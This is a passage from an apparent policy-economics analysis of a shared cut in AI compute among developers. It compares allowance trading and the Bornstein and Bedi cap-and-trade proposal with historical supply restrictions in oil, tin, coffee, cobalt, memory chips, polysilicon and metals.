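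Using a baseline from before anyone expected a cut would remove the reward for building up in advance, but it would hurt a fast-growing developer such as Anthropic. OPEC's members keep arguing over their baselines partly because old baselines hurt members that are growing quickly. A three-year average reduces the reward for a one-year build-up by two thirds, but it too puts a fast-growing developer at a disadvantage. A baseline that the government keeps updating is fairer to such a developer, but it gives every developer a permanent reason to use its full quota.

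### What two developers gain by trading

Suppose one developer has weak demand, and cutting *a* units of compute costs it a². Another has customers waiting, and cutting *b* units costs it 2b². Together they have to cut 30 units.

If each developer cuts 15 units, the cost is 225 for the one with weak demand and 450 for the busy one, or 675 in total. The last unit costs them about 30 and 60 respectively, so they can save money by shifting part of the cut to the developer with weak demand. The total is lowest when the last unit costs both the same, that is, when 2a = 4b. With a + b = 30, this gives cuts of 20 and 10, which cost 400 and 200, or 600 in total.

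Trade can produce this result if both developers start with an equal cut and allowances sell for 40 each. The developer with weak demand cuts 5 more units and sells 5 allowances for 200. The extra cut costs it 175, so it gains 25. The busy developer pays 200 for the allowances and saves 250 by cutting 5 fewer units, so it gains 50.

Trade also changes the temptation to cheat. A secret extra unit was worth about 60 to the busy developer and 30 to the other before trade, and is worth about 40 to both afterwards. The busy developer, which was the most likely to cheat, now has less reason to. The seller has more, because it could sell allowances and secretly keep using the compute. Inspectors would need to watch sellers at least as closely as buyers.

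A direct payment could achieve the same division, and Miklós-Thal showed that payments can turn cost differences into an advantage for a cartel. But in private negotiations each side has a reason to overstate its costs, as the oil firms did. A market price reduces this problem, because a developer only has to decide whether an allowance is worth 40 to it. With only a few large developers, however, one of them might be able to influence the price.

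A developer may also refuse to sell to a close rival. Trading would save the two developers 75 in total, but if the seller expects to lose more than 75 from its rival having 5 more units of compute, no price is acceptable to both. Developers in a close race may therefore trade very little, even when their costs differ greatly.

Allowances can also serve as compensation. In the first example of this section, the best total was 6 units of training, 2 for each developer, but the smallest developer lost 0.295 under that division. If the agreement gave the smallest 5 of the 6 allowances, the middle developer 1 and the largest none, the smallest could sell 3 at 0.10 each and come out slightly ahead. The other two would buy the allowances they needed and still be better off than without an agreement. Allowances based on equal ceilings or past use would not give the smallest developer enough. Even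 with 5 allowances, it might prefer to stay outside the agreement while the others cut, and the largest might find it hard to accept having to buy every allowance it uses.

### The 2026 proposal for AI cap-and-trade

In cap-and-trade, a government limits a total, distributes allowances and lets companies trade them. The best-known examples limit carbon emissions. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a system for the electricity that large AI companies use to run their models for customers. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They leave out training because they fear a limit on it would harm research.

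They reject equal allowances, which would force a company like OpenAI to turn customers away. They also prefer not to use the simplest past-use rule, which gives each company a fixed fraction of its earlier emissions or energy use, because it does less to encourage investment in efficiency. Their formula is

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of FLOP a company performs for customers, and the benchmark is the electricity that a fairly efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor lets the government favour or penalize particular companies. If a company's output is 100, and both the benchmark and the assistance factor are 1, it receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of electricity per FLOP, it can sell 20 of them. If it needs 1.25, it has to buy 25 more. Companies can also save allowances for later years. The government gives out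 the allowances for free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if it charges for them.

They prove that a company uses less compute when allowances have a price. In their model, a company's performance losses are x^(−k) when it uses x FLOP, each of which costs a. It then chooses

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) without the system and x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with it,

where b is the price of the allowances needed for one FLOP. If k is 1 and b equals a, the company uses 29% less. The number of free allowances has no effect, because using an allowance always means giving up the chance to sell it.

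However, the proof treats the allocation as fixed, while the formula ties it to output. A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark receives enough allowances for all its output, however large. If using more compute this year brings more allowances later, the company also has less reason to save allowances. The system would reward efficient use of electricity, but it would not cap total compute unless the government scaled all the allocations down to a fixed sum.

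As a shared cut, the system could backfire, because companies with chips that suit both serving customers and training could move them to training, which it doesn't limit. Bornstein and Bedi argue that a less concentrated industry would be safer, but they don't present the system as protection against catastrophe. They also acknowledge the objections that regulation can slow growth and burden small companies, and that national security may require the largest possible AI systems.

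### Why a unit of compute isn't like a tonne of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, so trading allowances doesn't change the total harm. The danger from compute may depend on who uses it. A developer near the frontier can use an extra unit to train a model stronger than any that exists, and it may also pay the most for allowances. Trading could then move compute to the developer with the largest training runs.

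Suppose the risk from each developer is proportional to the square of the compute in its largest run. Two developers with 10 units each create a risk of 100 + 100, or 200. If one buys 5 units from the other, the risk is 225 + 25, or 250. Total compute hasn't changed, but the risk is 25% higher. If the buyer acquires all 10 units, the risk is 400, twice the original level.

This also puts Bornstein and Bedi's aims in conflict with each other if someone applies their system to training. A small developer earns money by selling allowances, but each sale leaves it with less compute and its larger rival with more.

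A government could make buyers give up more than one allowance for each extra unit of compute. In this example, if the seller gives up 5 units, the buyer could use only about 3.2 more without raising the risk above 200. The exchange rate would have to depend on how risk grows with the size of a run, which nobody knows. Alternatively, the government could let developers use purchased allowances only to serve customers, but a developer could then shift its original allowances to training. A separate limit on the size of any training run would be harder to evade this way, though it would need regular adjustment as algorithms improve.

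Concentration isn't always harmful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger advantage has more room to be careful, so selling allowances to the leader could make the race safer. Selling them to the second-placed developer would have the opposite effect, because it would narrow the gap.

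## Evidence from commodity restrictions

For more than a century, governments and companies have tried to restrict the supply of oil, tin, coffee and many other goods. Most of them wanted to raise prices, which would be at most one of the motives for a shared cut in AI. But the participants were very unequal and had real money at stake, so their record is a useful check on the models' predictions.

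### How long cartels last and why they end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed nine samples of cartels and the histories of 19 cartelized industries. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) added a sample of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covered 120 cases from Brazil.

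| Cartels | Number | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| International, 1920–1939 | 71 | 8.3 |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 |
| Prosecuted in the United States, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 |
| International, convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 |
| Sanctioned in Brazil, 1999–2022 | 120 | 4 |

Cartel lifespans vary widely around the averages. About a fifth of the Brazilian cartels ended within three months, while the longest lasted around 20 years. The averages also depend on which cartels researchers count. The 71 cartels of the 1920s and 1930s lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 that the Second World War did not cut short lasted only 3.7. Many of the modern samples come from prosecutions, so they probably contain too few cartels that collapsed before anyone noticed them.

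Secret cheating seems to end fewer cartels than theory suggests. In the 19 industry histories, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels and disputes over terms ended about a quarter, while cheating ended less than a tenth. In four other samples, of 23 to 71 cartels each, "cheating and disagreement" accounted for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but this category combines secret breaches with open quarrels over shares. If AI developers behaved similarly, the growth of outsiders and arguments about baselines would threaten a shared cut at least as much as hidden training runs.

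The evidence on how differences between members affect a cartel is inconclusive. Levenstein and Suslow explain that one large member can steady a cartel by adjusting its own output, but the others may be unable to discipline it. They cite Symeonidis's study of 151 British industries, in which cartels became more common as concentration rose, but only up to a point. He suggests that firms in the most concentrated industries are too unequal to agree. Another possible reason is that a few very large firms can limit output without a formal agreement.

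Symeonidis also found that cartels were most common in industries with moderate growth. Rapid growth makes the future harder to predict and attracts new competitors. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, which is probably far outside the range of his data.

About a third of the 81 international cartels had a rule for compensating members when actual sales differed from the agreed shares. These cartels were significantly less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against cheating were more likely to break up. Retaliation may not be the cause, because a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish.

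Cartels were also less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy, as one would expect, since such a firm gives little weight to future profit. Market interest rates had no clear effect in this sample. However, Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013, found that high real interest rates made a breakup more likely.

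### How OPEC+ sets its quotas

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, was founded in 1960 and had 11 members in late 2026. Since 2016 it has coordinated output with Russia and other allies in a wider group, OPEC+, which had 21 members according to Mint's *OPEC+ keeps December oil output unchanged* (2026). Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their samples because governments pursue political influence and economic stability as well as profit. Many AI developers also have aims besides profit, which may make OPEC a more useful comparison.

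Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) distinguishes a country's baseline and quota from its capacity (what it could produce over a long period) and its actual output. If the cut is 10%, every extra 100,000 barrels a day in a country's baseline lets it produce another 90,000.

Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025) lists the quotas of eight leading members for the first quarter of 2026, and Arab News' *OPEC+ holds December oil output targets unchanged* (2026) lists those for December.

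| Quota (million barrels a day) | January–March 2026 | December 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.103 | 10.478 | 3.7% |
| Russia | 9.574 | 9.949 | 3.9% |
| Iraq | 4.273 | 4.431 | 3.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.411 | left in May | – |
| Kuwait | 2.580 | 2.676 | 3.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.569 | 1.628 | 3.8% |
| Algeria | 0.971 | 1.007 | 3.7% |
| Oman | 0.811 | 0.841 | 3.7% |

The increases come from gradually reversing a cut of 1.65 million barrels a day that the members agreed in 2023. Each country's increase is almost the same percentage, which avoids a dispute each time the group changes its total. But this also preserves the members' relative shares, so a country that wants a larger share has to argue for a higher baseline.

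Oil quotas were a poor measure of restraint in 2026, because a country that can't ship its oil will stay within its quota whether or not it wants to. Late in the year, most Gulf producers were still well below their quotas because the Iran war had disrupted their exports. Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE’s exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026) reports that OPEC's production fell by 27% in March alone.

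### Why Saudi Arabia sometimes cuts more than its share

Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 4 million in 1985, while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas. It then stopped supporting the price and pumped more oil. The price fell by more than half in 1986. In July 2023, Saudi Arabia again cut output on its own, by 1 million barrels a day.

Size helps explain this behaviour. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day, and that for a few months a 1% fall in supply raises the price by 12%, after other producers have responded. If Saudi Arabia cuts its output from 10 million to 9 million barrels, it sells 10% less at a 12% higher price, so its revenue rises by about 1%. If Kazakhstan cuts its output of 1.6 million barrels by 10%, the price rises by only about 2%, and its revenue falls by 8%. Kazakhstan would do much better to keep its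 output unchanged while Saudi Arabia cuts, which would raise Kazakhstan's revenue by 12%.

Over a longer period, buyers use less oil and outsiders drill more wells. If a 1% fall in supply then raises the price by only 5%, Saudi Arabia's revenue falls by about 5%. This is roughly why its restraint was so expensive in the 1980s. More recently, eight OPEC+ members raised production from April 2025 to win back customers from outsiders including the United States, Canada and Guyana, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *OPEC+ reaffirms planned pause on oil output hikes until March* (2025).

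Saudi Arabia can also use its spare capacity against other members. When Russia refused to join a deeper cut in March 2020, Saudi Arabia increased its output and offered discounts. Within weeks, as the pandemic reduced demand, the two countries agreed to the largest cut in the group's history.

A leading AI developer has less reason than Saudi Arabia to cut alone. Saudi Arabia can still sell the oil it leaves in the ground. At a constant price and a 5% interest rate, selling a barrel in ten years is worth about 61% as much as selling it today. A developer can't recover an hour of unused computing, and the chip loses value whether or not it runs.

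### Members that exceed their quotas

OPEC judges compliance using estimates from outside agencies rather than members' own reports. By this measure, Saudi Arabia produced almost exactly its quota in the first half of 2024, when its voluntary cuts were in force, while Iraq and Kazakhstan did not.

| Member | Period | Quota (million barrels a day) | Production | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | January–June 2024 | 8.98 | about 9.0 | about 0% |
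| Iraq | January–June 2024 | 4.00 | about 4.2 | 5% |
| Kazakhstan | January–June 2024 | 1.47 | about 1.57 | 7% |
| Kazakhstan | March 2025 | 1.47 | 1.85 | 26% |

Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, produces nearly all of the country's oil, so the government can order a cut. In Kazakhstan, foreign companies lead the three largest projects, which together produce most of the country's oil. Chevron owns half of the company that runs the largest, Tengiz, and the Kazakh state oil company owns a fifth. An expansion of Tengiz that began producing in January 2025 accounts for much of Kazakhstan's output above its quota that March. The companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on the expansion and had no reason to leave it idle to meet a quota they had never accepted. Kazakhstan's energy minister said that the government couldn't make the large projects cut output, and that cuts at older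 state-run fields would damage those fields.

Foreign companies run many of Iraq's large oil fields under contract, but the government in Baghdad can order them to produce less. It has had less control over oil from the Kurdistan region, which for years exported on its own. Iraq also depends on oil for most of its public revenue, so a cut is painful even when it would raise the price later.

The same distinction would matter in AI. A company can decide how much its own data centres compute, but a government that promised an industry-wide cut would need legal power over the companies, and without it would be in Kazakhstan's position. A developer has even less control over a model whose weights it has published.

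OPEC+ asks members that exceed their quotas to compensate by producing less later. In the first half of 2024, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia exceeded theirs by averages of about 200,000, 100,000 and 80,000 barrels a day, respectively. The three countries first planned to compensate by September 2025, but a later schedule ran to June 2026. According to Rigzone, the eight leading members were still promising in November 2025 to compensate for everything they had overproduced since January 2024.

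Postponement weakens such a scheme, but the results for the 81 international cartels suggest that it may still be better than a price war. In AI, compensation would work for some limits but not others. A developer that sold too much one month could sell less the next, but it couldn't give back a stronger model it had trained with extra compute.

### Baselines and exits

Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its baseline. Its output had been falling for years because its fields were ageing and investment was low. OPEC+ gave it a quota of 1.11 million barrels a day, but Angola wanted 1.18 million. The same set of agreements gave a larger quota to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose capacity was growing. Angola's exit hardly affected the market, because the country had almost no spare capacity and its output did not rise afterwards.

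The UAE had the opposite problem, a quota well below its planned capacity. News Ghana's *UAE Quits OPEC After Nearly Six Decades in Historic Energy Shift* (2026) reports that its state oil company had spent $150 billion and was close to a capacity of 5 million barrels a day, which it planned to reach by 2027. Its quota for the first quarter of 2026 was 3.41 million, which would have left almost a third of the planned capacity idle. The UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. In a statement quoted in Rigzone's *UAE Withdraws from OPEC, OPEC+*, one of its ministers cited the country's "true production capability and its national interest".

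If the UAE eventually produces 5 million barrels a day, it will exceed its quota at the start of 2026 by about 1.6 million. That would offset roughly four fifths of the main cut still in force in late 2026, which is about 2 million barrels a day across most OPEC+ members.

The UAE is also hard to punish. In Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026), Simon Flowers of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie says that the UAE can balance its budget at a much lower oil price than its peers, so it could better withstand a period of low prices. This fits the earlier models in which a low-cost firm is the hardest to hold in an agreement. But the exit isn't a clean test of those models, because relations with Saudi Arabia had been worsening for years and Iran, another OPEC member, had attacked the UAE with missiles and drones. The war also prevented the UAE from exporting much oil,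 so it had little to lose at first if other members responded by raising their own output.

OPEC+ had hoped to settle arguments about baselines by measuring every member's capacity. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026), OPEC+ hired the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton to assess most members. Other firms assessed Russia and Venezuela, and Iran supplied its own data. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low. A 10% cut from that figure would leave Iraq with 4.43 million, almost exactly its quota in December 2026.

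At a meeting on 29 November 2026, the members accepted the review as the reference for their 2027 baselines but allowed further talks with the consultants until the end of March. They postponed the decision on new quotas to June 2027. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan also disputed the review's result, and that Iraq had warned it might leave unless it got a higher quota. On the consultants' figures, Iraq could produce only 11% above its quota if it left, whereas the UAE's planned capacity was 47% above its quota for early 2026. Iraq's threat is therefore weaker, unless its capacity is higher than the consultants found.

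An outside expert thus did not end the dispute, even though oil fields are easier to measure than a developer's ability to make progress. Baselines that depend on capacity, like those that depend on past use, reward a build-up. An AI developer could raise its quota by buying chips it wasn't allowed to use.

### Does OPEC restrain output at all?

Economists have tested for decades whether OPEC's members produce less than they otherwise would, and they still disagree. In 1985 James Griffin compared quarterly data for individual countries from 1971 to 1983. If members share a market, each one's output should rise and fall with the output of the others, whereas if they compete, it should depend on the price instead. Griffin found that a loose form of market sharing fitted all 11 OPEC members he studied, while the competitive model fitted most non-members better.

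Later studies were more sceptical. James Smith argued in 2005 that many earlier tests were too weak to tell the theories apart. His own results suggested that OPEC's members cooperate, but less effectively than a perfect cartel because they have difficulty reaching a consensus. Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera found in 2011 that members had switched between more and less cooperative periods from 1974 to 2004, but that the price was on average no higher than one would expect if a few large producers had each pursued their own profit.

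The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated in 2014 that OPEC members had produced more than their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. He found no sign that membership made countries produce less, and suggested that they valued it mainly for its political prestige.

A country can break its quota and still make most of the agreed cut. Suppose a country could produce 5 million barrels a day and has a quota of 4 million. If it produces 4.2 million, it exceeds the quota but still makes four fifths of the cut. A quota can also look strict when it only matches what the country could produce anyway, as the case of Angola suggests. Measuring restraint therefore requires knowing what each country would have produced without an agreement. This would be even harder to estimate for AI developers, whose plans change every few months.

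### Tin: high prices and low-cost outsiders

In the cartel samples that Levenstein and Suslow review, three tin agreements that began between 1929 and 1935 each lasted two or three years. The International Tin Agreements, which began in 1956, lasted much longer. They included consuming countries as well as producers, and they combined export quotas with a buffer stock. The stock's manager bought tin with the members' money when the price fell too low and sold some when it rose too high.

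Demand for tin was weak in the early 1980s, partly because aluminium was replacing it in cans. The members cut their permitted exports by almost 40%, and the manager kept buying. But Brazil, which was not a member, had discovered rich deposits that were cheap to mine, and its output nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1985. China also exported more, and smugglers took tin out of member countries. Bolivia, whose deep mines had some of the highest costs in the world, had stayed out of the last agreement because it wanted a higher price.

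The manager ran out of money in October 1985, leaving debts of several hundred million pounds. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, and the price soon fell by about half. The most important difference between producers was their production costs. The supported price was too low for Bolivia but extremely profitable for Brazil, and the members bore the cut and financed the stock that made Brazil's expansion possible.

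Computing power can't be stored, so a shared cut in AI couldn't have a buffer stock, and outsiders would immediately feel the effect of released chips on prices. The growth of low-cost outsiders is more likely to happen in AI too. The buffer stock also made the agreement's weakness hard to see until the money ran out. Government payments to developers for idle chips could do the same by keeping members in the agreement while outsiders caught up.

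### Coffee: enforcement by the buyers

Coffee producers tried three agreements among themselves in the late 1950s, each lasting one to three years. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 added the main importing countries, including the United States. Its quotas were in force from 1963 to 1972 and again for most of the period from 1980 to 1989.

Importing countries did much of the enforcement. Each shipment from a member needed a certificate of origin, and customs officers could turn away coffee without one. Importing members also limited how much they bought from producers outside the agreement. A small producer that wanted to exceed its quota therefore could not easily sell the excess to its best customers. It could still sell to countries outside the agreement, usually at a discount, and some of this coffee later reached the main markets under false papers.

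Importers were willing to pay more for coffee largely for political reasons. During the Cold War, the United States wanted to support Latin American economies. By the late 1980s this motive had weakened, and American buyers resented that exporters sold coffee more cheaply to non-members. They also wanted more of the mild coffee that Central American countries grew. Those countries asked for larger quotas, but Brazil, which held about 30% of the total, refused to give up any of its share. The members suspended the quotas in July 1989, and the price fell by roughly half within months.

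Size mattered less among these producers while an outside enforcer punished cheating. But the old baseline favoured the largest member, and the enforcer stopped supporting the agreement when its own interests changed. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a group of governments that refused market access or chips to developers without proof of compliance. Chips are shipped across borders and could carry certificates much as coffee did, but customs officers can't inspect AI services delivered over networks. If governments themselves feared a catastrophe, they might have a more lasting motive to enforce an agreement than they had with coffee.

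### Cobalt: one state and its companies

The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries and alloys. The country suspended exports in February 2025 because the price was very low, and replaced the ban with quotas in October. It limited exports to 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of the roughly 220,000 tonnes it produced in 2024. The price rose from about $10 a pound before the ban to more than $20 by the end of 2025.

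A country with such a large share can gain by acting alone. If it sells 44% as much cobalt at 2.4 times the price, it earns about 5% more and keeps the rest of the metal. One government controls the exports, so it doesn't need to persuade other countries to join or worry that one will leave. The mining companies can complain about their quotas, but they can't legally keep exporting if they refuse them.

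The burden on the companies is nevertheless very unequal. The government divided most of the limit according to past exports. China's CMOC, which had expanded rapidly, received a quota of about 31,000 tonnes for 2026, a little over a quarter of its 2024 production. The Swiss company Glencore, which had grown less, received about 23,000 tonnes, roughly two thirds of its 2024 production in the country. The baseline reached back several years, so it hurt the fast-growing company most, as a similar baseline would hurt Anthropic. But CMOC's losses are smaller than these figures suggest, because cobalt is a by-product of its copper mines and it can store the cobalt while it continues to sell copper.

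The United States could cut most of the world's supply of AI compute without a treaty, as the Congo can with cobalt, because American companies own most of that compute. Some of these chips are in other countries, however, and the developers that use them could lobby for exemptions far more effectively than foreign mining companies can in the Congo. A cut could also encourage the use of foreign chips and more efficient algorithms, just as higher cobalt prices favour Indonesian producers and cobalt-free batteries.

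## Evidence from industrial restrictions

Brazil could expand its tin output because it had discovered rich deposits, but anyone with enough money and skill can build a chemical plant or a chip factory. AI companies build data centres in the same way, so attempts to limit manufacturing are a better guide than tin to how fast outsiders could replace the compute that others cut.

### Memory chips: the largest maker cut last

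Phone and computer makers stockpiled memory chips during the pandemic, then bought far fewer in 2022. By April 2023, chip prices had fallen by about 70% in nine months, according to Reuters' *Samsung to cut chip output to ride out downturn; shares rally* (2023). Three companies made about 95% of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, with Samsung making a little over 40% and SK Hynix and Micron together making about half.

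The smaller companies reacted first. Micron reduced its planned investment by more than 30% in September 2022, and SK Hynix announced in October that it would more than halve its own. In November, Micron also cut production by about 20%. Samsung had long insisted on "no artificial production cuts" (Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Electronics' Operating Profit Falls Below 1 Trillion Won*). It announced its first cut on 7 April 2023, calling it "meaningful" but not disclosing its size.

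Samsung stood to gain by waiting while its competitors cut output. If it supplied 45% of the market and they cut their output by 20%, total supply would fall by 11% and Samsung's market share would rise to 51%. It would also get a higher price for every chip without giving up any sales.

Samsung could also withstand low prices for longer than SK Hynix. In the first quarter of 2023, SK Hynix lost about 67 won for every 100 won of sales. Samsung's chip division lost 4.58 trillion won that quarter, according to DW's *Samsung records lowest quarterly profit in 14 years* (2023), or about 33 won for every 100 won of sales. The comparison is rough because that division also makes chips other than memory. But Samsung ended 2022 with about 100 trillion won more cash than debt, while SK Hynix had more debt than cash. Earlier price wars had driven out weaker competitors, including Germany's Qimonda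 in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, so a rich company that expects to survive one may prefer to let it continue.

Samsung reversed its position and announced a production cut when its customers had full warehouses and its chip division was making its first operating loss since 2009. On the morning of the announcement, its shares rose by 4.5% and SK Hynix's by 5.6%. One would expect this if the largest firm's cut helps its competitors at least as much as itself, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

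*Samsung's chip output cut* (Kim and Hwang, 2023) reports that Samsung cut only its current output and continued to invest in factories and research to strengthen its lead. SK Hynix gave up some future capacity as well as current output. A limit on AI output alone would leave the richest developers free to keep investing in their lead, as Samsung did.

The companies made these decisions separately, and nobody has proved that they agreed on them. Suspicion was natural because Samsung, SK Hynix's predecessor and others had admitted to fixing DRAM prices around 2000. But each company had its own reasons to cut and could read its competitors' public announcements. In 2022, an American appeals court rejected a claim that the three had colluded in an earlier period, partly because following a competitor's lead can be in a firm's own interest.

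Prices began to recover in late 2023, helped by demand for memory in AI servers. The chipmakers had cut output without an agreement, but only when extra chips were hard to sell. In 2026, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so cutting output would have cost it far more than it cost the chipmakers.

### Polysilicon: large firms offer to buy out small ones

Polysilicon is the purified silicon used in solar panels, and China makes about 95% of the solar-grade supply. Caixin Global's *Solar Industry Faces Rocky Road to Capacity Consolidation* (2025) reports that Chinese capacity grew from 400,000 tonnes a year in 2020 to 3.23 million at the end of 2024. The price fell from a peak of 300,000 yuan a tonne in 2022 to 34,400 yuan in June 2025, below most companies' production costs.

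In July 2025, 11 Chinese polysilicon producers discussed buying about 700,000 tonnes of capacity from five other companies and closing it. *China polysilicon firms plan $7 billion fund* (Howe, 2025) reports a bigger plan that GCL, one of the largest producers, described soon afterwards. Producers would raise 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and close at least 1 million tonnes of capacity, and a committee would set quotas for the remaining 2 million. GCL's investor relations director compared the arrangement to OPEC.

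If the closures raised the price by 10,000 yuan a tonne and the remaining companies sold 1.4 million tonnes a year, those companies would earn an extra 14 billion yuan a year and recover the 50 billion in about three and a half years. But a company that stayed open without contributing would also get the higher price. Much of the capacity was already idle, so closing it would mainly stop the owners from restarting it when the price rose.

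The plan ran into several problems:

- The prospect of a deal raised the price of polysilicon, which made the sellers less willing to accept a low offer. Spot prices rose by almost 40% in about a month.
- The buyers were short of money. GCL and Tongwei, the largest producer, were both making losses.
- Local governments had reasons to resist. Officials' careers depend partly on jobs and growth, and many local governments own shares in solar companies.
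- It was unclear how much capacity there was to buy. According to Caixin Global, 400,000 of the 700,000 tonnes belonged to Hoshine, but Hoshine reported a capacity of only 50,000 tonnes at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

In December 2025, ten shareholders, mostly producers, set up a company in Beijing to carry out the consolidation. Its registered capital was 3 billion yuan, or 6% of the planned fund. OPIS's *China Launches Platform for Polysilicon Consolidation; Industry Awaits Supply-Side Impact* lists the largest stakes, including 30.35% for Tongwei, 16.79% for GCL, 11.13% for Daqo and 10.12% for Xinte. Based on the capacities in National Business Daily's *硅料头部企业杭州开会划定价格底线？* (2026), each of these four firms held between 0.34 and 0.36 percentage points of the new company for every 10,000 tonnes of capacity. The producers evidently accepted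 capacity as a basis for sharing the cost.

### The regulator steps in

China's leaders wanted an end to the price war, but the competition regulator objected to the producers' plan for ending it. On 6 January 2026, the regulator summoned the industry association and the main producers to a meeting, according to pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). Six firms in the plan had nearly 2.5 million tonnes of capacity, compared with 700,000 for the rest of the industry. The regulator objected that they were coordinating output and sales, dividing the market according to how much capital each contributed, and squeezing their customers' margins. It banned agreements on capacity, production, prices and profit sharing, as well as the exchange of information about prices and output.

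Polysilicon futures fell by about 9% on 8 January and 8% the next day. By late July, the spot price was only 30,000 to 32,000 yuan a tonne. Weak demand and large stocks contributed to the low price, and the ban may have too. The analyst Johannes Bernreuter, quoted in PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026), had called the earlier price increases unsustainable because they encouraged producers to build up stocks.

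The government then issued rules for all producers, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). These included limits on energy use, which take effect in January 2027, and common accounting standards that help officials identify sales below cost. The energy limits affect inefficient plants most and don't require competitors to agree on who should close. In August, eight producers publicly promised not to sell below cost, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*.

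The regulator also allowed Tongwei to buy Qinghai Lihao, another of the eight. SMM (2026) puts the two companies' combined capacity at 980,000 tonnes, about 30% of the total. A merged company can close its own plants without the kind of agreement between competitors that competition law forbids.

On 11 October, leading polysilicon producers met again in Hangzhou to discuss output cuts. Some reports mention a minimum price of 43,000 yuan a tonne, but one participant told National Business Daily that they hadn't discussed prices. No ministry took part, according to SMM's *Weekend Polysilicon Industry Meeting Held Again!*, and some market participants doubted that producers would keep to a minimum price for long.

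A common minimum price would affect the producers differently. Granular silicon, which GCL makes by a cheaper process, was selling for about 40,300 yuan, according to the Securities Times. Its makers would have to raise their price by about 7%, which would reduce the discount that attracts their customers.

Production fell afterwards, from 120,400 tonnes in September to 88,100 in November. The industry association's silicon branch expected about 85,000 in December, according to 第一财经's *硅业分会：预计12月国内多晶硅产量将减至8.5万吨左右，环比降幅约3.5%* (2026). It is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the meeting, because plants in south-western China often stop in winter, when hydropower becomes more expensive, and the industry also had large unsold stocks. These exceeded 560,000 tonnes in October, over six months of production at November's rate, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).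 Few buyers were placing new orders, so the quoted price was a poor guide to what a large sale would have fetched.

A firm with large cash reserves may be less willing to cut output because it can wait for others to close. Daqo lost about 2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 but produced 72.5% more than a year earlier, according to 第一财经. It had about 11 billion yuan in cash, deposits and similar assets, enough to cover losses at that rate for roughly four years. The increase in output isn't evidence of cheating, because Daqo had produced unusually little in 2025.

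### Steel and aluminium: limits by government order

In 2016, China's government announced that it would close 100 to 150 million of the country's roughly 1.1 billion tonnes of steel capacity within five years. It set aside 100 billion yuan, mainly for workers who lost their jobs in steel and coal, and gave each province a target. Local governments often protected their mills, so the central government sent inspectors.

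The industry reached the upper target by 2018, but recorded steel output rose from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than 1 billion in 2020. Part of the increase was statistical, because the government had also shut illegal furnaces whose output had never appeared in the official figures, and legal mills took over their customers. But many of the mills that closed had been idle, and the remaining mills ran harder. AI developers could similarly meet a capacity target by retiring chips they hardly used.

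The limit on aluminium was stricter. In 2017, the government capped smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year and made companies close unlicensed smelters. China Hongqiao, the country's largest producer, had to close more than 2.6 million tonnes of capacity. A company that wants to build a smelter must now obtain capacity rights from a smelter that closes, often by buying them. Output has since levelled off near the cap, although Chinese companies have begun building smelters in Indonesia.

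Aluminium smelters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 770 megawatts continuously, as much as a very large data centre. A government that controls land and electricity could probably enforce a cap on data centres as it can on smelters. However, the electricity needed to make a tonne of aluminium has changed little in years, while better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same data centres, so a fixed cap would limit AI less and less.

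### Vitamins and citric acid: cartels with growing outsiders

The citric acid cartel of the early 1990s consisted of the American company Archer Daniels Midland and four European producers. According to Bos and Harrington, its members had 60% of world production when the cartel began. As in the lysine cartel, members that exceeded their quotas had to buy from those that had sold too little. The cartel also offered lower prices to selected customers to win them back from Chinese suppliers, which were not members.

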